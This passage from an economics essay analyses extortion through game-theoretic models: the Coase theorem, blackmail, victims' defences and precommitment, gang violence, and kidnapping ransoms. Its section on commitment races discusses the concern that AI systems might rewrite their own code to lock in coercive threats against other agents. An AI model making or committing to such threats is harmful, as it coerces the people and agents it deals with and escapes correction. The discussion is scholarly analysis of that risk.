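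### Whether competition protects the victim

In 1972 Demsetz developed another argument, that competition among extortionists would drive the price of extortion down to zero. Competition lowers prices among ordinary sellers because the buyer needs only one of them. If ten people offer to mend a farmer's fence, they undercut each other to get the job. But if ten people threaten him, he needs all ten to stay away, so they have no reason to undercut each other.

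How much the farmer pays then depends largely on whether the owners' threats overlap. If any one steer would trample all the wheat, buying off nine owners is useless while the tenth remains, so the farmer may well pay nobody. If each steer would trample a different $50 worth, he has reason to pay each owner separately, and the other nine don't lower the price. In the gang model of Mehlum and colleagues, rivals could raise it.

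Other defenders, including Boyd and Mohring in 1971, argued that a victim's rents limit how much an extortionist can take. Rents here are what the farmer earns beyond what his land and labour would earn in their next-best use. If they come to $60 a year, he will leave rather than pay more, so an extortionist who wants to go on collecting will ask for less. The threat then only changes who gets the $60. A single extortionist might well show this restraint, but four neighbours who each held out for $20 would demand $80 in total and drive the farmer away, even though all four would have done better to settle for less. Regan complained that defenders of the theorem tended to assume people would reach an agreement simply because it was in their joint interest.

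Competition can also remove the profit from extortion without removing the waste. Suppose a pen costs only $5, and the farmer will pay $20 to buy off just one of the people who build pens, chosen at random. Up to four people can build pens without losing money on average. If four do, they spend a total of $20 on pens to collect $20 from the farmer.

A better defence depends on who can make threats. Holderness (1989) distinguished closed classes of people, which one can join only by buying the right from a current member, from open classes, which anyone can join for free. If only the owner of Carl's plot can trouble the farmer, the right to collect $20 a year would add $400 to the price of the plot at 5 per cent interest. A buyer would then earn an ordinary return on the extra $400, so he would have no special reason to become a nuisance.

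Medema finds this defence more convincing than the appeal to zero transaction costs, and argues that closed classes with fully specified rights rule out extortion altogether. They do solve the problem of newcomers, but it is less clear that they stop Carl, who already owns his plot and can still build a pen to raise the price of a right that is undoubtedly his. Many kinds of extortion are also open to anyone. For example, a gang can threaten a shop without first buying the building next door.

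Payments can attract harmful businesses even if nobody makes a threat. Medema (2014), in *The World(s) in the Model(s)*, traces this argument to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi in 1965 and the economists David Bramhall and Edwin Mills in 1966. If farmers pay ranchers to keep fewer cattle, ranching becomes more profitable and more people take it up. Calabresi withdrew the argument in 1968, reasoning that further bargaining would solve the long-run problem just as it had solved the short-run one. Medema remarks that this amounts to using the theorem to prove itself.

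Custom may protect farmers where the law doesn't. In Shasta County, California, cattle owners were liable for damage by their animals in only one half of the county. Robert Ellickson's 1986 study found that they took responsibility for their animals in both halves, because their neighbours expected it. By Wellisz's reasoning, the ranchers who weren't liable were passing up easy income. This is some evidence that people who have to go on living side by side don't use every legal right for profit, though we can learn little from it about extortion between strangers.

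### What counts as a cost of bargaining

Coase knew about the problem before he published his 1960 paper. David Cavers of Harvard Law School had put the extortion objection to him in 1958–59, when both were fellows at a research centre at Stanford. In a 1959 paper on broadcasting, Coase added a footnote excluding money that people spend "solely to establish a claim". Carl's pen is an example of such spending. The 1960 paper omits this qualification, and Medema calls the omission a mystery.

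Without the footnote, whether the theorem holds depends on what "transaction costs" means. Coase listed finding someone to deal with, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. The pen is none of these, so on his list people could still build empty pens in a world without transaction costs. Douglas Allen later defined transaction costs much more broadly, as the resources people use to establish and maintain property rights. On that definition the pen, the gang's guns and the shopkeeper's shutters are all transaction costs. If transaction costs are zero, none of them can exist, and the theorem holds.

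The wide definition saves the theorem by assuming away what its critics were worried about. Veljanovski complained that a theorem protected this way has more in common with astrology than with the study of markets. Medema and Zerbe accept that the theorem may be a tautology, but point out that Coase never claimed it was realistic. Coase compared studying a world without transaction costs to divining the future from the entrails of a goose. He wanted to show that the standard case for taxing harmful activities also rested on an unrealistic assumption, and then to study a world with transaction costs.

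In such a world, making bargaining cheaper may increase extortion. Robert Cooter observed in 1982 that free communication makes it easier to send threats as well as offers. If letters cost nothing, Carl can send threats to every farmer in the county.

Full information is a more promising safeguard. Medema concludes that the theorem holds only if everyone knows what everyone else knows, and that this shared knowledge would effectively rule out manipulation by threats. A farmer who knows that Carl would lose $10 on the steer can ignore his threat, but only if he also knows that Carl, unlike Sam with his device, cannot commit himself to carrying it out.

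Because so many assumptions were left open, both sides could be right about their own models. Medema (2014), in *‘A magnificent business prospect . . .’*, concludes that the theorem had no settled meaning in the 1970s, and that economists' verdicts on extortion depended on the frameworks and assumptions they chose. Americans and Australians held separate debates on the subject at the same time, and neither group showed any sign of having read the other. The dispute matters less for understanding extortion than it did for the theorem, because defenders who assumed that preparing a threat is free or impossible did not disagree with the critics about what happens when it is possible but not free.

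### Fighting over the right itself

Coase's argument begins once the law has assigned the right. McChesney notes in *What'd I Say?* (2004) that the assumption of costless bargaining applies only from that point on, since defining rights is costly. In *The Coase Theorem in a Rent-Seeking Society* (1995), Jung, Krutilla, Viscusi and Boyd object that people will spend resources beforehand to influence who gets the right.

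In the original example, the rancher receives $40 a year from the farmer if he has the right, and no money changes hands if the farmer has it, so the decision is worth $40 a year to each of them. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on lawyers and lobbying. Each then does best to spend $10, given that the other does the same, and together they spend $20 before they start to bargain. The bargain saves only $20, the difference between the value of the wheat and the steer's earnings, so the contest over the right uses up the whole benefit of settling the matter efficiently.

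The result matters for extortion, even though neither party here is an extortionist, because a right to cause a nuisance is worth more to someone who can charge for not using it. Carl would lobby for a right to keep cattle on land where cattle lose money. Medema and Zerbe answer the rent-seeking objection with Allen's definition, which counts lobbying for a right as another transaction cost. This definition protects the theorem but doesn't recover the $20.

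### Paying people to dig up secrets and bury them

Blackmail raises the same issue, and most legal systems prohibit it. A blackmailer demands money for keeping quiet about something true and embarrassing. He is often free to publish the secret or keep it to himself, but he commits a crime if he offers to sell his silence. It is hard to see at first why this should be a crime, especially since the victim may prefer paying to being exposed.

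In his 1988 lecture "Blackmail", Coase argued on economic grounds that a blackmailer uses resources to collect information he will suppress once he is paid, and that those resources would be better used to produce something of value. Ginsburg and Shechtman argued similarly in *Blackmail: An Economic Analysis of the Law* (1993) that if blackmail were legal, people would find it profitable to uncover secrets just to conceal them again.

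Suppose an investigator can spend $200 to discover a councillor's long-finished affair. No newspaper would pay for the story, but the councillor would pay up to $1,000 to keep it quiet. If blackmail is legal, the investigator does the work and sells his silence for, say, $500. The public learns nothing, and the $200 worth of work has produced nothing. The investigation is the equivalent of Carl's pen. If a ban on blackmail works, the investigator can't collect the $500 and has no reason to investigate.

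The argument is weaker if the investigator has another buyer. If a newspaper would pay $300 for the story, he will investigate even if blackmail is illegal. He also has his own reason to publish, so asking the councillor to outbid the newspaper isn't extortion as defined here, although the law may treat it as blackmail.

The argument from wasted effort is weaker still if the blackmailer learned the secret by accident. A neighbour who happened to see the councillor through a window has made no effort to find anything out, and a payment to her would only transfer money. The usual answer is that a court can't easily distinguish her from a neighbour who spent a month at the window, and that a legal market for lucky discoveries would give people a reason to start watching. This seems right, but it justifies banning blackmail in her case only because the ban is easier to enforce that way. Most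 people would say that she has wronged the councillor however she learned the secret, and wasted effort doesn't explain why.

The most serious objection is that some secrets ought to be costly to keep. Suppose a clerk can falsify an account, earning himself $1,000 and costing his employer $3,000. If there is a one in four chance that a blackmailer will find out and charge him $5,000, his expected loss is $1,250, and the fraud no longer pays. On this view, blackmail does some good by deterring fraud as a fine would, even though the blackmailer keeps the money and intends to hide what he finds.

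The investigator's incentives would differ from a policeman's, though. His income depends on how much people fear exposure, which is a poor guide to how much harm they have done, and he would earn as much from a hidden illness as from a fraud. He also has no reason to want the clerk to stop, because next year's fraud would bring him another payment. And the employer, who never hears of the fraud, cannot recover the $3,000 or move the clerk to a job without access to the accounts. A reward for reporting fraud would give the investigator a reason to look for it without giving him a reason to hide it. Nobody offers a reward, however, for exposing conduct that people think wrong but the law allows, such as the councillor's affair. For such conduct, the case for legal blackmail depends on whether deterrence justifies having strangers look for it, including in the lives of people who have not done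 it.

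## Theory: what victims spend on defence and on binding themselves not to pay

A victim can reduce the value of an extortionist's weapon by making herself harder to hurt or by binding herself not to pay. Either may mean the weapon earns him nothing, but both have drawbacks, including some for other people.

### A shield against the device

Sam's device would do 6 of harm to Ruth at a cost to him of 2, so he gets 7 of the 10 from their project and she gets 3. Suppose she can buy a shield that cuts her loss from 6 to 2. If their talks fail, each now loses 2, so v falls from 4 to 0 and they go back to 5 each. The shield saves Ruth 2, so she will pay up to 2 for it.

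The waste depends on who buys what, and when. Suppose the device costs 1.5 and the shield costs 1:

| | Sam | Ruth | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither buys anything | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Sam buys the device and Ruth has no shield | 5.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Sam buys the device, then Ruth buys the shield | 3.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Ruth buys the shield first and Sam sees it | 5 | 4 | 1 |

If Ruth buys the shield before Sam buys his device, he can see that the device would gain him nothing, so he doesn't buy it. If she buys the shield after he has armed, both have wasted their money.

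If Sam knows that a victim can still get a shield in time, he will expect her to buy one as soon as he arms, so he won't arm. She then doesn't need the shield, and nothing is wasted. She has to buy one in advance only if a shield takes longer to put up than a threat takes to make, or if Sam doesn't know that she could get one.

Ruth can also deter him with much less than full protection. At a price of 1.5, the device is worth buying only if it would do her more than 5 of harm. A shield that cut her loss from 6 to just under 5 would therefore keep him from buying the device, and save her the whole 2. If she bought the same shield after he had armed, it would save her only about 0.5.

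If each has to choose without seeing what the other has bought, neither can settle on a fixed choice, because Sam wants the device only if Ruth has no shield, and Ruth wants the shield only if Sam has the device. In equilibrium, Sam buys the device half the time and Ruth buys the shield a quarter of the time. The average waste is 1, the same as when Ruth buys first, but one time in eight they both buy.

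Ruth's other defence, a device of her own, would also bring v back to 0. Unlike a shield, though, the device would let her threaten Sam, so it would be worth having even if he were unarmed, and it gives him a reason to arm.

### Protection that sends the gang next door

Ruth's shield affects only her and Sam. But on a street of shops, one owner's protection changes the risk for everyone else, and the potential victim in Shavell's analysis leaves this effect out of her calculation.

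Suppose a gang has enough men to extort only one of two shops, for $100 a week. It prefers a shop without steel shutters, and otherwise picks at random. Shutters cost $30 a week. If neither owner has them, each expects to lose $50 a week to the gang. Putting them up reduces an owner's expected loss by $50 whatever the other does. If the other shop has no shutters, the gang goes there instead. If the other shop has them, the owner's chance of being extorted falls from 100% to 50%. So both owners put up shutters. The gang still collects $100 a week, and each owner still expects to lose $50 to it, but together they now also spend $60 a week on shutters.

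A similar effect arises when shops buy protection from armed men instead of locksmiths. In the model of *Market-based Extortion*, the chance that a bandit visits an unprotected target equals the number of roving bandits divided by the number of unprotected targets. With 20 bandits and 100 unprotected shops, the chance is 20 per cent. If half the shops buy protection and the number of bandits stays the same, the chance rises to 40 per cent for the rest, which gives them more reason to buy protection too. Even newcomers who only sell protection therefore increase the risk to shops that don't buy it.

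Other kinds of protection make extortion less profitable in general, and people buy too little of them. Suppose ten shops each pay $20 a week to a gang that spends $120 a week on men and petrol. A watchman who cost $60 a week would make the gang give up. No owner would hire him on her own, because she would spend $60 to save $20. If all ten shared the cost, each would pay $6 to save $20, but each would do better if the other nine paid. If they fail to agree, the town wastes $120 a week on the gang's men and petrol instead of $60 on the watchman.

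How one shop's defences affect its neighbours depends on whether the gang can see them. Shutters divert the gang to shops without them, while a silent alarm that might be in any shop makes the whole street a less attractive target.

However, victims acting together can spend more on defence than the waste it prevents. If the gang spent only $40 a week, the owners together would still save $200 by paying a watchman $60. But most of that $200 was a transfer rather than waste, and the watchman would use up more labour than the gang did.

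In his survey *The political economy of organized crime*, Skaperdas (2001) observes that once somebody is guarding one house, it costs little more to guard the house next door. He asks why shopkeepers don't organise their own patrols. Part of his answer is that each would like the others to do the work, though a small group of neighbours can sometimes overcome this problem. He thinks the gang itself is the larger obstacle. Shopkeepers who are willing to watch for burglars may not be willing to fight armed men, so they pay the gang and stay friendly with it, since it is their only protector.

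A shopkeeper's refusal to pay also affects his neighbours. It helps them if he gets away with it, but may frighten them into paying if he loses his shop. *The Extortion Relationship* (2016) describes a computer simulation with 1,000 shopkeepers, in which each payment is 100 and a punished shopkeeper gradually forgets the experience. When punishing someone cost the gang 1,000, one punishment used up the payments of ten obedient shops. In that case, if all the extortionists were real mafiosi, the gangs ran short of money to punish refusals. Each refusal made the next one safer, more shopkeepers refused, and in the end nobody paid. In another version, the shopkeepers also took notice of what happened to their neighbours, and the gangs could keep control with far fewer punishments.

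### What people stop producing

In the model in *Extortion* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 1998), the main harm is the lasting loss and distortion of useful production, together with the destruction of property, rather than spending on shutters and watchmen, which at least appears in someone's accounts. An earlier version with the same title (Konrad and Skaperdas, 1994) also lists lost production first, but has wasteful competition among gangs in place of destruction.

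Extortion reduces production because a business with more to lose has to pay more. Kumar and Skaperdas (2007), in *On the Economics of Organized Crime*, explain that firms under extortion invest less and avoid anything that is easy to destroy. Suppose a carpenter can install a large saw that would earn him $60 a week, or buy hand tools that would earn him $45 and that he can take home at night. If the gang would charge him another $20 a week once he had the saw, he would keep only $40, so he buys the hand tools. The town loses $15 a week of production and the gang gains nothing from it, even though nobody has threatened him over the saw.

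The same reasoning applies to skills. Kumar and Skaperdas fear that able young people in gang territory will become good at violence instead of a trade and find it hard to change later. Skaperdas suggests that such effects on ordinary business may be larger than the resources gangs use up directly. That is plausible, since a gang of ten men can discourage investment in a whole district, but he offers no estimate.

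### Why more police can mean more gang activity

Konrad and Skaperdas also found that gangs may increase their activity when police protection increases. In their model, as *The Extortion Relationship* summarises it, a shopkeeper pays if the demand is smaller than the damage he expects from refusing, which is the chance of punishment times the harm it would do. The chance of punishment depends on the efforts of the gang and the police.

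An example with invented numbers shows how the result can arise. A shop is worth 100 to its owner, and a gang would destroy all of that value if the owner refused to pay and the police failed to stop it. Suppose the gang's chance of success equals its share of the total spending by gang and police, a common assumption in models of conflict. If the police spend 4 and the gang spends 16, the chance is 80 per cent and the gang can demand 80. No other level of spending would give it a larger profit.

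Now the police raise their spending to 9. If the gang still spent 16, its chance of success would fall to 64 per cent and it could demand only 64. But the gang now gains more from extra spending than it did when it faced almost no police and was already close to certain of success. It therefore raises its spending by 5, to 21, which raises the payment from 64 to 70. In the words of the 1994 version, gangs do this "to recoup tribute losses".

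| Police spending | Gang spending | Payment | Gang's profit | Police and gang spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80 | 64 | 20 |
| 9 | 21 | 70 | 49 | 30 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 49 | 21 | 30 | 9 | 70 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The gang's activity rises until the police spend 25, and then falls. Its profit and the shopkeeper's payment fall throughout, so more gang activity doesn't mean that the police are failing. But total spending rises throughout, so in this example more policing never reduces the resources used up in the conflict. The case for more policing has to rest on production instead. A shopkeeper who keeps 70 out of every 100 has a much better reason to buy the saw than one who keeps 20, and lost production was supposed to be the main harm.

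The 1994 version concluded that a community needs to be able to commit resources for the long term. One reason may be that, with these numbers, a town that raised police spending from 4 to 9 and then gave up, alarmed by the gang's reaction, would have stopped well before that reaction began to weaken. Investors also need to believe that the police will still be there in a few years. Konrad and Skaperdas also found that gangs that look ahead often cause less waste than short-sighted ones, though not always, presumably because a gang that expects to return next year has some interest in not destroying the shop.

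Deterrence can also backfire by increasing the number of gangs. *Gangs and Crime Deterrence* (Mansour, Marceau and Mongrain, 2022) shows that stronger deterrence reduces illegal output when the set of gangs is fixed. But under some conditions it also leads to more competing gangs, which raises total output and may lower prices. The model is of illegal goods production, so it doesn't carry over directly to protection money, where rivals may raise the price.

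### Binding oneself not to pay

Ruth could save the price of the shield if Sam knew that she would never accept less than half, because the device would then be useless to him for getting money. Such a precommitment uses hardly any resources when it works, but it has to meet three conditions.

Sam has to know about it. If he doesn't, he buys the device and demands 7, and Ruth's resolve has deterred nobody.

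The commitment not to pay also has to be hard to undo. Once Sam is ready to use the device, giving in would leave Ruth with 3 and holding out would leave her with −6, so a promise that costs her less than 9 to break will not hold. If she also has a shield, holding out leaves her with −2 and the gap shrinks to 5, so defence makes her refusal easier to believe. Backups do the same for a victim of ransomware. Posting a bond of 10 with a friend may not be enough, because Sam could pay the friend to release her, just as Schelling's seller could have the buyer's bet released. The English law against paying tribute to pirates was harder to undo, because the pirates could not buy their victims an exemption.

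And she has to bind herself before Sam does, since otherwise her refusal only ensures that both of them suffer.

Even a precommitment that meets all three conditions for most extortionists will fail with some, who won't have heard of it or will think Ruth is bluffing. Suppose that without it she would pay everyone who threatened her, at a cost of 2 each time. Suppose also that with it, anyone who still threatens her carries out the threat, leaving her with −6 instead of 5, a loss of 11. The precommitment is then worth having only if it deters more than nine in eleven of the people who would otherwise have threatened her.

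When the demand is small compared with the harm, binding oneself not to pay has to deter a larger share of threats to be worthwhile. A victim who could settle for 5 and stands to lose 100 needs to deter more than 95 per cent of them. Small demands therefore make it risky for victims to bind themselves, which may help explain why shopkeepers put up with small weekly payments for years.

Binding oneself not to pay also reduces flexibility. Ruth may bind herself when the most harm anyone can do to her is 6, and later meet somebody who can do 60. A rule with exceptions for such cases would be safer for her, but extortionists would then know what kind of threat to prepare.

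A strict rule can block harmless deals too. The farmer could stop Carl's extortion by binding himself never to pay anyone to keep cattle away. But then he couldn't pay Coase's rancher, who isn't threatening anybody, $40 a year to do without a steer that tramples $50 worth of wheat. The rancher would keep the steer, the farmer would be $10 a year worse off, and the two together would lose the $20 a year that their bargain saves. The farmer could instead bind himself to pay only people who would have kept cattle even with no chance of being paid. He would then have to tell them apart from extortionists, and Carl would have a reason to make his cattle look profitable.

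### Why it matters who commits first

Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, study what happens when players can commit themselves one after another, not only to an action but to a plan such as "if you do this, I will do that". One of their games has these payoffs, with Row's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Without commitments, Column plays Left, which is better for him whatever Row does. Row therefore plays Top, and both get 2. Now suppose Column can commit first. He commits to playing Right if Row plays Top and Left if Row plays Bottom. Row would get 0 from Top and 1 from Bottom, so she plays Bottom, and Column gets 3. She has conceded to his threat to give up 2 of his own to cost her 2. But if Row can commit first, she commits to Top. Column's best reply is Left, and she keeps her 2.

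Harrenstein and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, committing first to a plan that depends on the other player's choice can never hurt the player who commits. Committing first to a fixed action can hurt, because in a game like rock-paper-scissors the other player can then choose the action that beats it. A player who instead commits first to the plan "whatever you choose, I will play what beats it" wins.

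With three players, a player can do better by committing later. In another of their games, Row and a third player, Mat, always receive the same payoff. If Mat has to commit before the others, Column can hold both of them to a payoff of 1. If Row commits first and Mat last, they get 2 each. A group of victims with the same interests should therefore care which of them takes a public stand.

Harrenstein and colleagues assume that circumstances decide the order in which people commit and that nobody can break a commitment. In a real dispute, each side may claim to have committed first. Ruth can argue that she never needed to bind herself, because she has always been a person who would refuse. Some writers on decision theory hold that a precommitment is just a fact about how someone will act, so it doesn't matter when she announced it. On their view, anyone who wishes she had bound herself to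 refuse can simply refuse.

Others reply that being first depends on who learns what, and when. If Ruth discovers that Sam is certain to use the device unless she pays, paying is better for her in this case, even if she would have liked to be known as someone who never pays. She is "first" only if he learns about her character before he makes up his mind. The reply seems right about how to persuade Sam, but it gives neither of them a better claim to have been first, because he can say just as truthfully that he has always been a person who carries out his threats.

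### The race to commit

If the first to commit has the advantage, both sides will want to hurry. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents who judge every action only by its expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents threaten others whenever they expect to gain from it, and give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters more. Each can therefore gain a great deal by committing before the other does. As in the dispute between Sam and Ruth, "before" refers to the order in which they learn about each other, not to clock time.

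The danger is that both sides commit too soon. Each would make a better commitment after learning more about the other and thinking for longer, but the other may commit first in the meantime. Both therefore bind themselves earlier than they would if they could agree to wait.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people. His concern is with AI systems, which might bind themselves by rewriting their own code, as people can't do at will. They might also care less about reputation. He adds that people do make brutal threats where nobody keeps order. He isn't certain that the problem is large, and the essay has no model of how early such agents would commit or how often this would end badly for them.

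His opponents reply, with good reason, that a sound reasoner would ignore commitments made to exploit her. Sam hurries to commit because he expects Ruth to give in when she finds out. If she acts as though he had never committed, he gains nothing by hurrying. If he can foresee this, he won't commit at all, so Ruth doesn't need to commit before he does.

That last condition is demanding, because Sam has to know how she reasons and must not be the sort of person who would ignore her policy in turn. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about superintelligent AI, proposed resisting such pressure by committing yourself before working out what the other side will do. A note added within days reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. In any case, two parties who both commit this way can easily make commitments that clash.

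Ruth also has to recognise which commitments are exploitative, and honest people disagree about that. In Kokotajlo's example, two agents each resolve to punish bullying, but one defines it by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose two farmers have to divide 100 sacks of grain, and the first can store only 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each farmer the same fraction of the most he could get, so the first receives 33 and the second 67. If each adopts the rule that favours him, the first claims 50 and the second claims 67. Neither is trying to exploit the other, but each sees the other's claim as attempted extortion that he should ignore.

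## Theory: why refused threats are sometimes carried out

Suppose Sam demands 7 of the 10 from the joint project, and Ruth refuses. He can put the device away and take 5, or use it and end up with −2, which leaves him 7 worse off and gets him nothing from her. Yet if extortionists never carried out refused threats, nobody would have a reason to pay them.

Sam might use the device after Ruth refuses because he has bound himself to do so, because other people he hopes to threaten are watching, or because he loses his temper. He might also have misjudged how much Ruth would put up with. That mistake would explain why she refused, but we would still need one of the other three reasons to explain why he harmed her.

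### When both sides have bound themselves

The idea that bargaining is a struggle to commit oneself goes back to Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). If both sides succeed in committing themselves, both lose. Dutta (2023) contrasts this idea with the two standard models of bargaining over time, one based on alternating offers and the other on reputation.

Suppose Ruth can't tell whether Sam has bound himself to use the device or is bluffing. By binding herself to accept no less than 5, she gains 2 if he is bluffing and loses 9 if he isn't. She therefore gains on average only if the chance that he has bound himself is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

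Sam has a similar calculation to make. Suppose that if neither is bound, Ruth thinks there is an even chance that he would use the device, so they settle on 6 for him and 4 for her. Sam's payoff comes first:

| | Ruth is not bound | Ruth is bound to accept no less than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam is not bound | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Sam is bound to demand 7 | 7, 3 | −2, −6 |

Ruth and Sam would each like to be the only one bound. If Sam is uncommitted, Ruth now gains only 1 by binding herself, because she would get 4 from him anyway. She should therefore bind herself only if the chance that he is bound is below one in ten. Sam should bind himself only if the chance that she is bound is below one in eight. The game has one equilibrium in which only Sam binds himself and another in which only Ruth does. In a third, Sam binds himself one time in ten and Ruth one time in eight, so both are bound one time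 in 80, and their joint payoff is then −8 instead of 10.

A loss of 18 once in 80 projects averages about 0.2 per project, which is small, but this assumes that each side judges the other correctly. If each believes there is only a one in twenty chance that the other is bound, binding itself is not reckless by its own estimate, so both do it and breakdown is certain.

Vincent Crawford's 1982 model suggests that the danger remains even if most commitments are easy to drop. In the model, each side privately knows how much it would lose by backing down. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), every equilibrium of the model carries some risk of disagreement when a large loss is unlikely. A plausible reason is that people who can probably back out easily have little to lose by trying to commit themselves. Both sides therefore try, and occasionally both discover that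 they can't back out.

Sam can reduce the risk by demanding less, because a smaller demand makes Ruth's commitment weaker. Suppose going back on her word would lower Ruth's payoff by 8. If Sam demands 7, giving in leaves her with 3 − 8 = −5, which is better than the −6 she would get from the device, so she gives in. If he demands 9, giving in leaves her with 1 − 8 = −7, so she holds out.

### Preparing before the victims know

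A threat may also be credible because the extortionist has already paid to carry it out. For example, someone who brings a hopeless lawsuit to get a settlement can pay a lawyer the full fee in advance. Going to trial then costs nothing extra, so the threat is believable.

*Credible threats in extortion* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 1997) applies this to a gang that decides how much to invest in violence before it approaches its victims, who are uncertain how much it has invested. With few potential victims, the only equilibrium has no extortion. When there are many, this equilibrium disappears. The remaining equilibria, which require threats to be credible at each stage, all have extortion and some expected loss from violence.

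An invented example shows why the number of victims matters. A gang can hire arsonists for 100 and then burn any number of shops at no further cost. It demands 20 from each shopkeeper, who would lose 50 in a fire. Until a shop burns, nobody can tell whether the gang has hired any arsonists.

In a town with four shops, the gang could collect at most 80, less than the arsonists cost. The shopkeepers know this, so they refuse, and the gang stays away.

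In a town with 20 shops, the shopkeepers can't all safely assume that the gang is bluffing. If they did, the gang could hire the arsonists, burn the first shop that refused and collect 380 from the other 19. But they can't all be certain to pay either, because then the gang would bluff and save its 100. So neither side can be sure what the other will do.

In one equilibrium of this example, the gang hires arsonists 40 per cent of the time. A shopkeeper who refuses then expects to lose 40 per cent of 50, which is the 20 that the gang demands, so he is indifferent between paying and refusing. The first shopkeeper refuses about 26 per cent of the time, just often enough to make the arsonists worth their fee. The others pay if he pays, and otherwise wait to see whether his shop burns. Overall, it burns about one time in ten, even though everyone has reasoned correctly about the odds.

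Having more victims makes the gang's investment more profitable but doesn't necessarily lead to more fires. With 101 shops, a single refusal puts so much money at stake that the first shopkeeper needs to refuse only one time in 20, and the chance of a fire falls to 2 per cent. A big town may therefore have a large extortion business with little visible violence.

### A kidnapper who asks for too much

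The gang in this example burns a shop because doing so costs it nothing extra and frightens the other shopkeepers. A kidnapper usually has less to gain from killing a hostage. *A simple game model of kidnapping* (Selten, 1976) assumes that he may do it anyway, and that he is more likely to the further the family's offer falls below his demand.

The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage, and then demands a ransom D. The family offers an amount C between 0 and D. With probability a(1 − C/D), where a is between 0 and 1, the kidnapper kills the hostage against his own interests. Otherwise he chooses freely between killing the hostage and releasing him for C. Finally, the police catch the kidnapper with probability q. If they catch him after he has released the hostage, the family gets its money back.

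In this model, a kidnapper who chooses freely always releases the hostage, because killing brings him no money and may bring him a heavier punishment. The only danger to the hostage is therefore the risk a(1 − C/D), and the family has to decide how much to pay to reduce it.

Suppose a is one half, the police catch the kidnapper a quarter of the time, and the family would regard the hostage's death as equivalent to losing $900,000. Its best offers are then as follows:

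| Demand | Family's best offer | Chance that the kidnapper kills the hostage |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $400,000 | 0% |
| $600,000 | $300,000 | 25% |
| $800,000 | $200,000 | 37.5% |
| $1,200,000 | $0 | 50% |

The family pays any demand up to $400,000 in full. Above that, the family offers less as the demand rises, because each extra dollar does less to reduce the risk. The kidnapper therefore does best to demand exactly $400,000. The general formula for this demand is a/(1 + a) times W/(1 − q), where W is the family's loss if the hostage dies.

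A kidnapper who knows W never asks for more than the family will pay, so nobody dies in Selten's equilibrium. But suppose he mistakes a family of modest means for a rich one and thinks W is $1.8 million. He demands $800,000 and they offer $200,000. The chance that he kills the hostage is now more than one in three. An extortionist's ignorance about the victim can therefore lead him to carry out a threat that would otherwise have ended in a settlement.

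Better policing can raise the ransom. If the police catch kidnappers half the time instead of a quarter, the best demand rises from $400,000 to $600,000, because the family is more willing to pay when it is more likely to get the money back. The kidnapper doesn't gain, since he expects to keep $300,000 in both cases. If being caught is as bad for him as losing $800,000, his expected profit of $100,000 becomes an expected loss of $100,000, and he gives up kidnapping. Higher ransoms can therefore be a sign of better policing, as long as kidnappings also fall.

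In Selten's model, the police are equally likely to catch the kidnapper whether he releases or kills the hostage. *Kidnapping Model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) allows these probabilities to differ. If the police are more likely to catch him after a killing, releasing the hostage is still his best choice. If they are much more likely to catch him after a release, for example because the hostage can describe his face, killing may become the rational choice. If his chance of capture were 90 per cent after a release and 20 per cent after a killing, a ransom of $400,000 would be worth only $40,000 to him on average, which is little compensation for the extra risk of capture.

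Iqbal and colleagues also assume that a family suffers more if the killer remains at large. Raising the chance of capture after a killing therefore slightly reduces the loss the family expects from a killing, so the family will pay less to prevent it. If the family's loss is $1 million with the killer free and $700,000 with him in prison, raising that chance from one third to two thirds lowers the kidnapper's best demand from $400,000 to about $356,000. They conclude that the police should spend any extra resources on cases in which the hostage has died.

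This advice depends on the model's assumption about killings that go against the kidnapper's interests. In the model, their probability depends only on the offer, the demand and the constant a, so harsher pursuit prevents none of them once the kidnapper has made his demand. A kidnapper who feared the police might control his temper better, which would make the policy more useful than the model shows. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that apparent temper may reflect a belief that the family could pay but won't. They also mention a version in which some danger remains even when the family pays in full.

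### Making an example of someone

Neither Sam nor the kidnapper had to consider how carrying out a threat would affect later ones. Suppose instead that Sam plans to threaten other people after Ruth. Using the device on her leaves him 7 worse off than settling for 5. If using it persuades each later victim to accept 3 instead of holding out for 5, he gains 2 from each, so he comes out ahead if there are at least four such victims.

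The essay *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* illustrates this argument with an extortionist, such as a blackmailer, a mafia or an empire, that has twenty targets. If one target resists, the extortionist carries out the threat once, and the other nineteen obey. The extortionist may even hope that somebody will resist, because carrying out one punishment and getting full obedience from nineteen targets is better than getting grudging, partial obedience from all twenty.

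Precommitment protects a victim much less when others are watching. If Sam and Ruth are the only people in the world and he knows that she will never pay, he gains nothing by threatening her. But if others are watching, he may threaten her because he knows she will refuse. Punishing someone who can't be moved shows the others that he carries out threats even when it seems pointless.

Hard bargaining doesn't work this way. If a buyer becomes known for walking away from every house priced above $16,000, sellers will prefer other buyers, whereas a shopkeeper can't choose who threatens him. The difference shrinks when there is only one buyer. When a reader of the essay raised the case of a dominant retailer that squeezes its suppliers, the essay's author replied that this was closer to extortion, because small suppliers had nowhere else to go.

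The essay doesn't explain why the nineteen believe that Sam will go on punishing people when he loses something each time. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) offers an explanation. In its model, one long-lived extortionist deals with a series of victims. Each victim sees what happened to the earlier ones, and thinks there is a small chance that the extortionist is "tough", meaning that he punishes every refusal however much he loses by it. An ordinary extortionist can profit by imitating a tough one.

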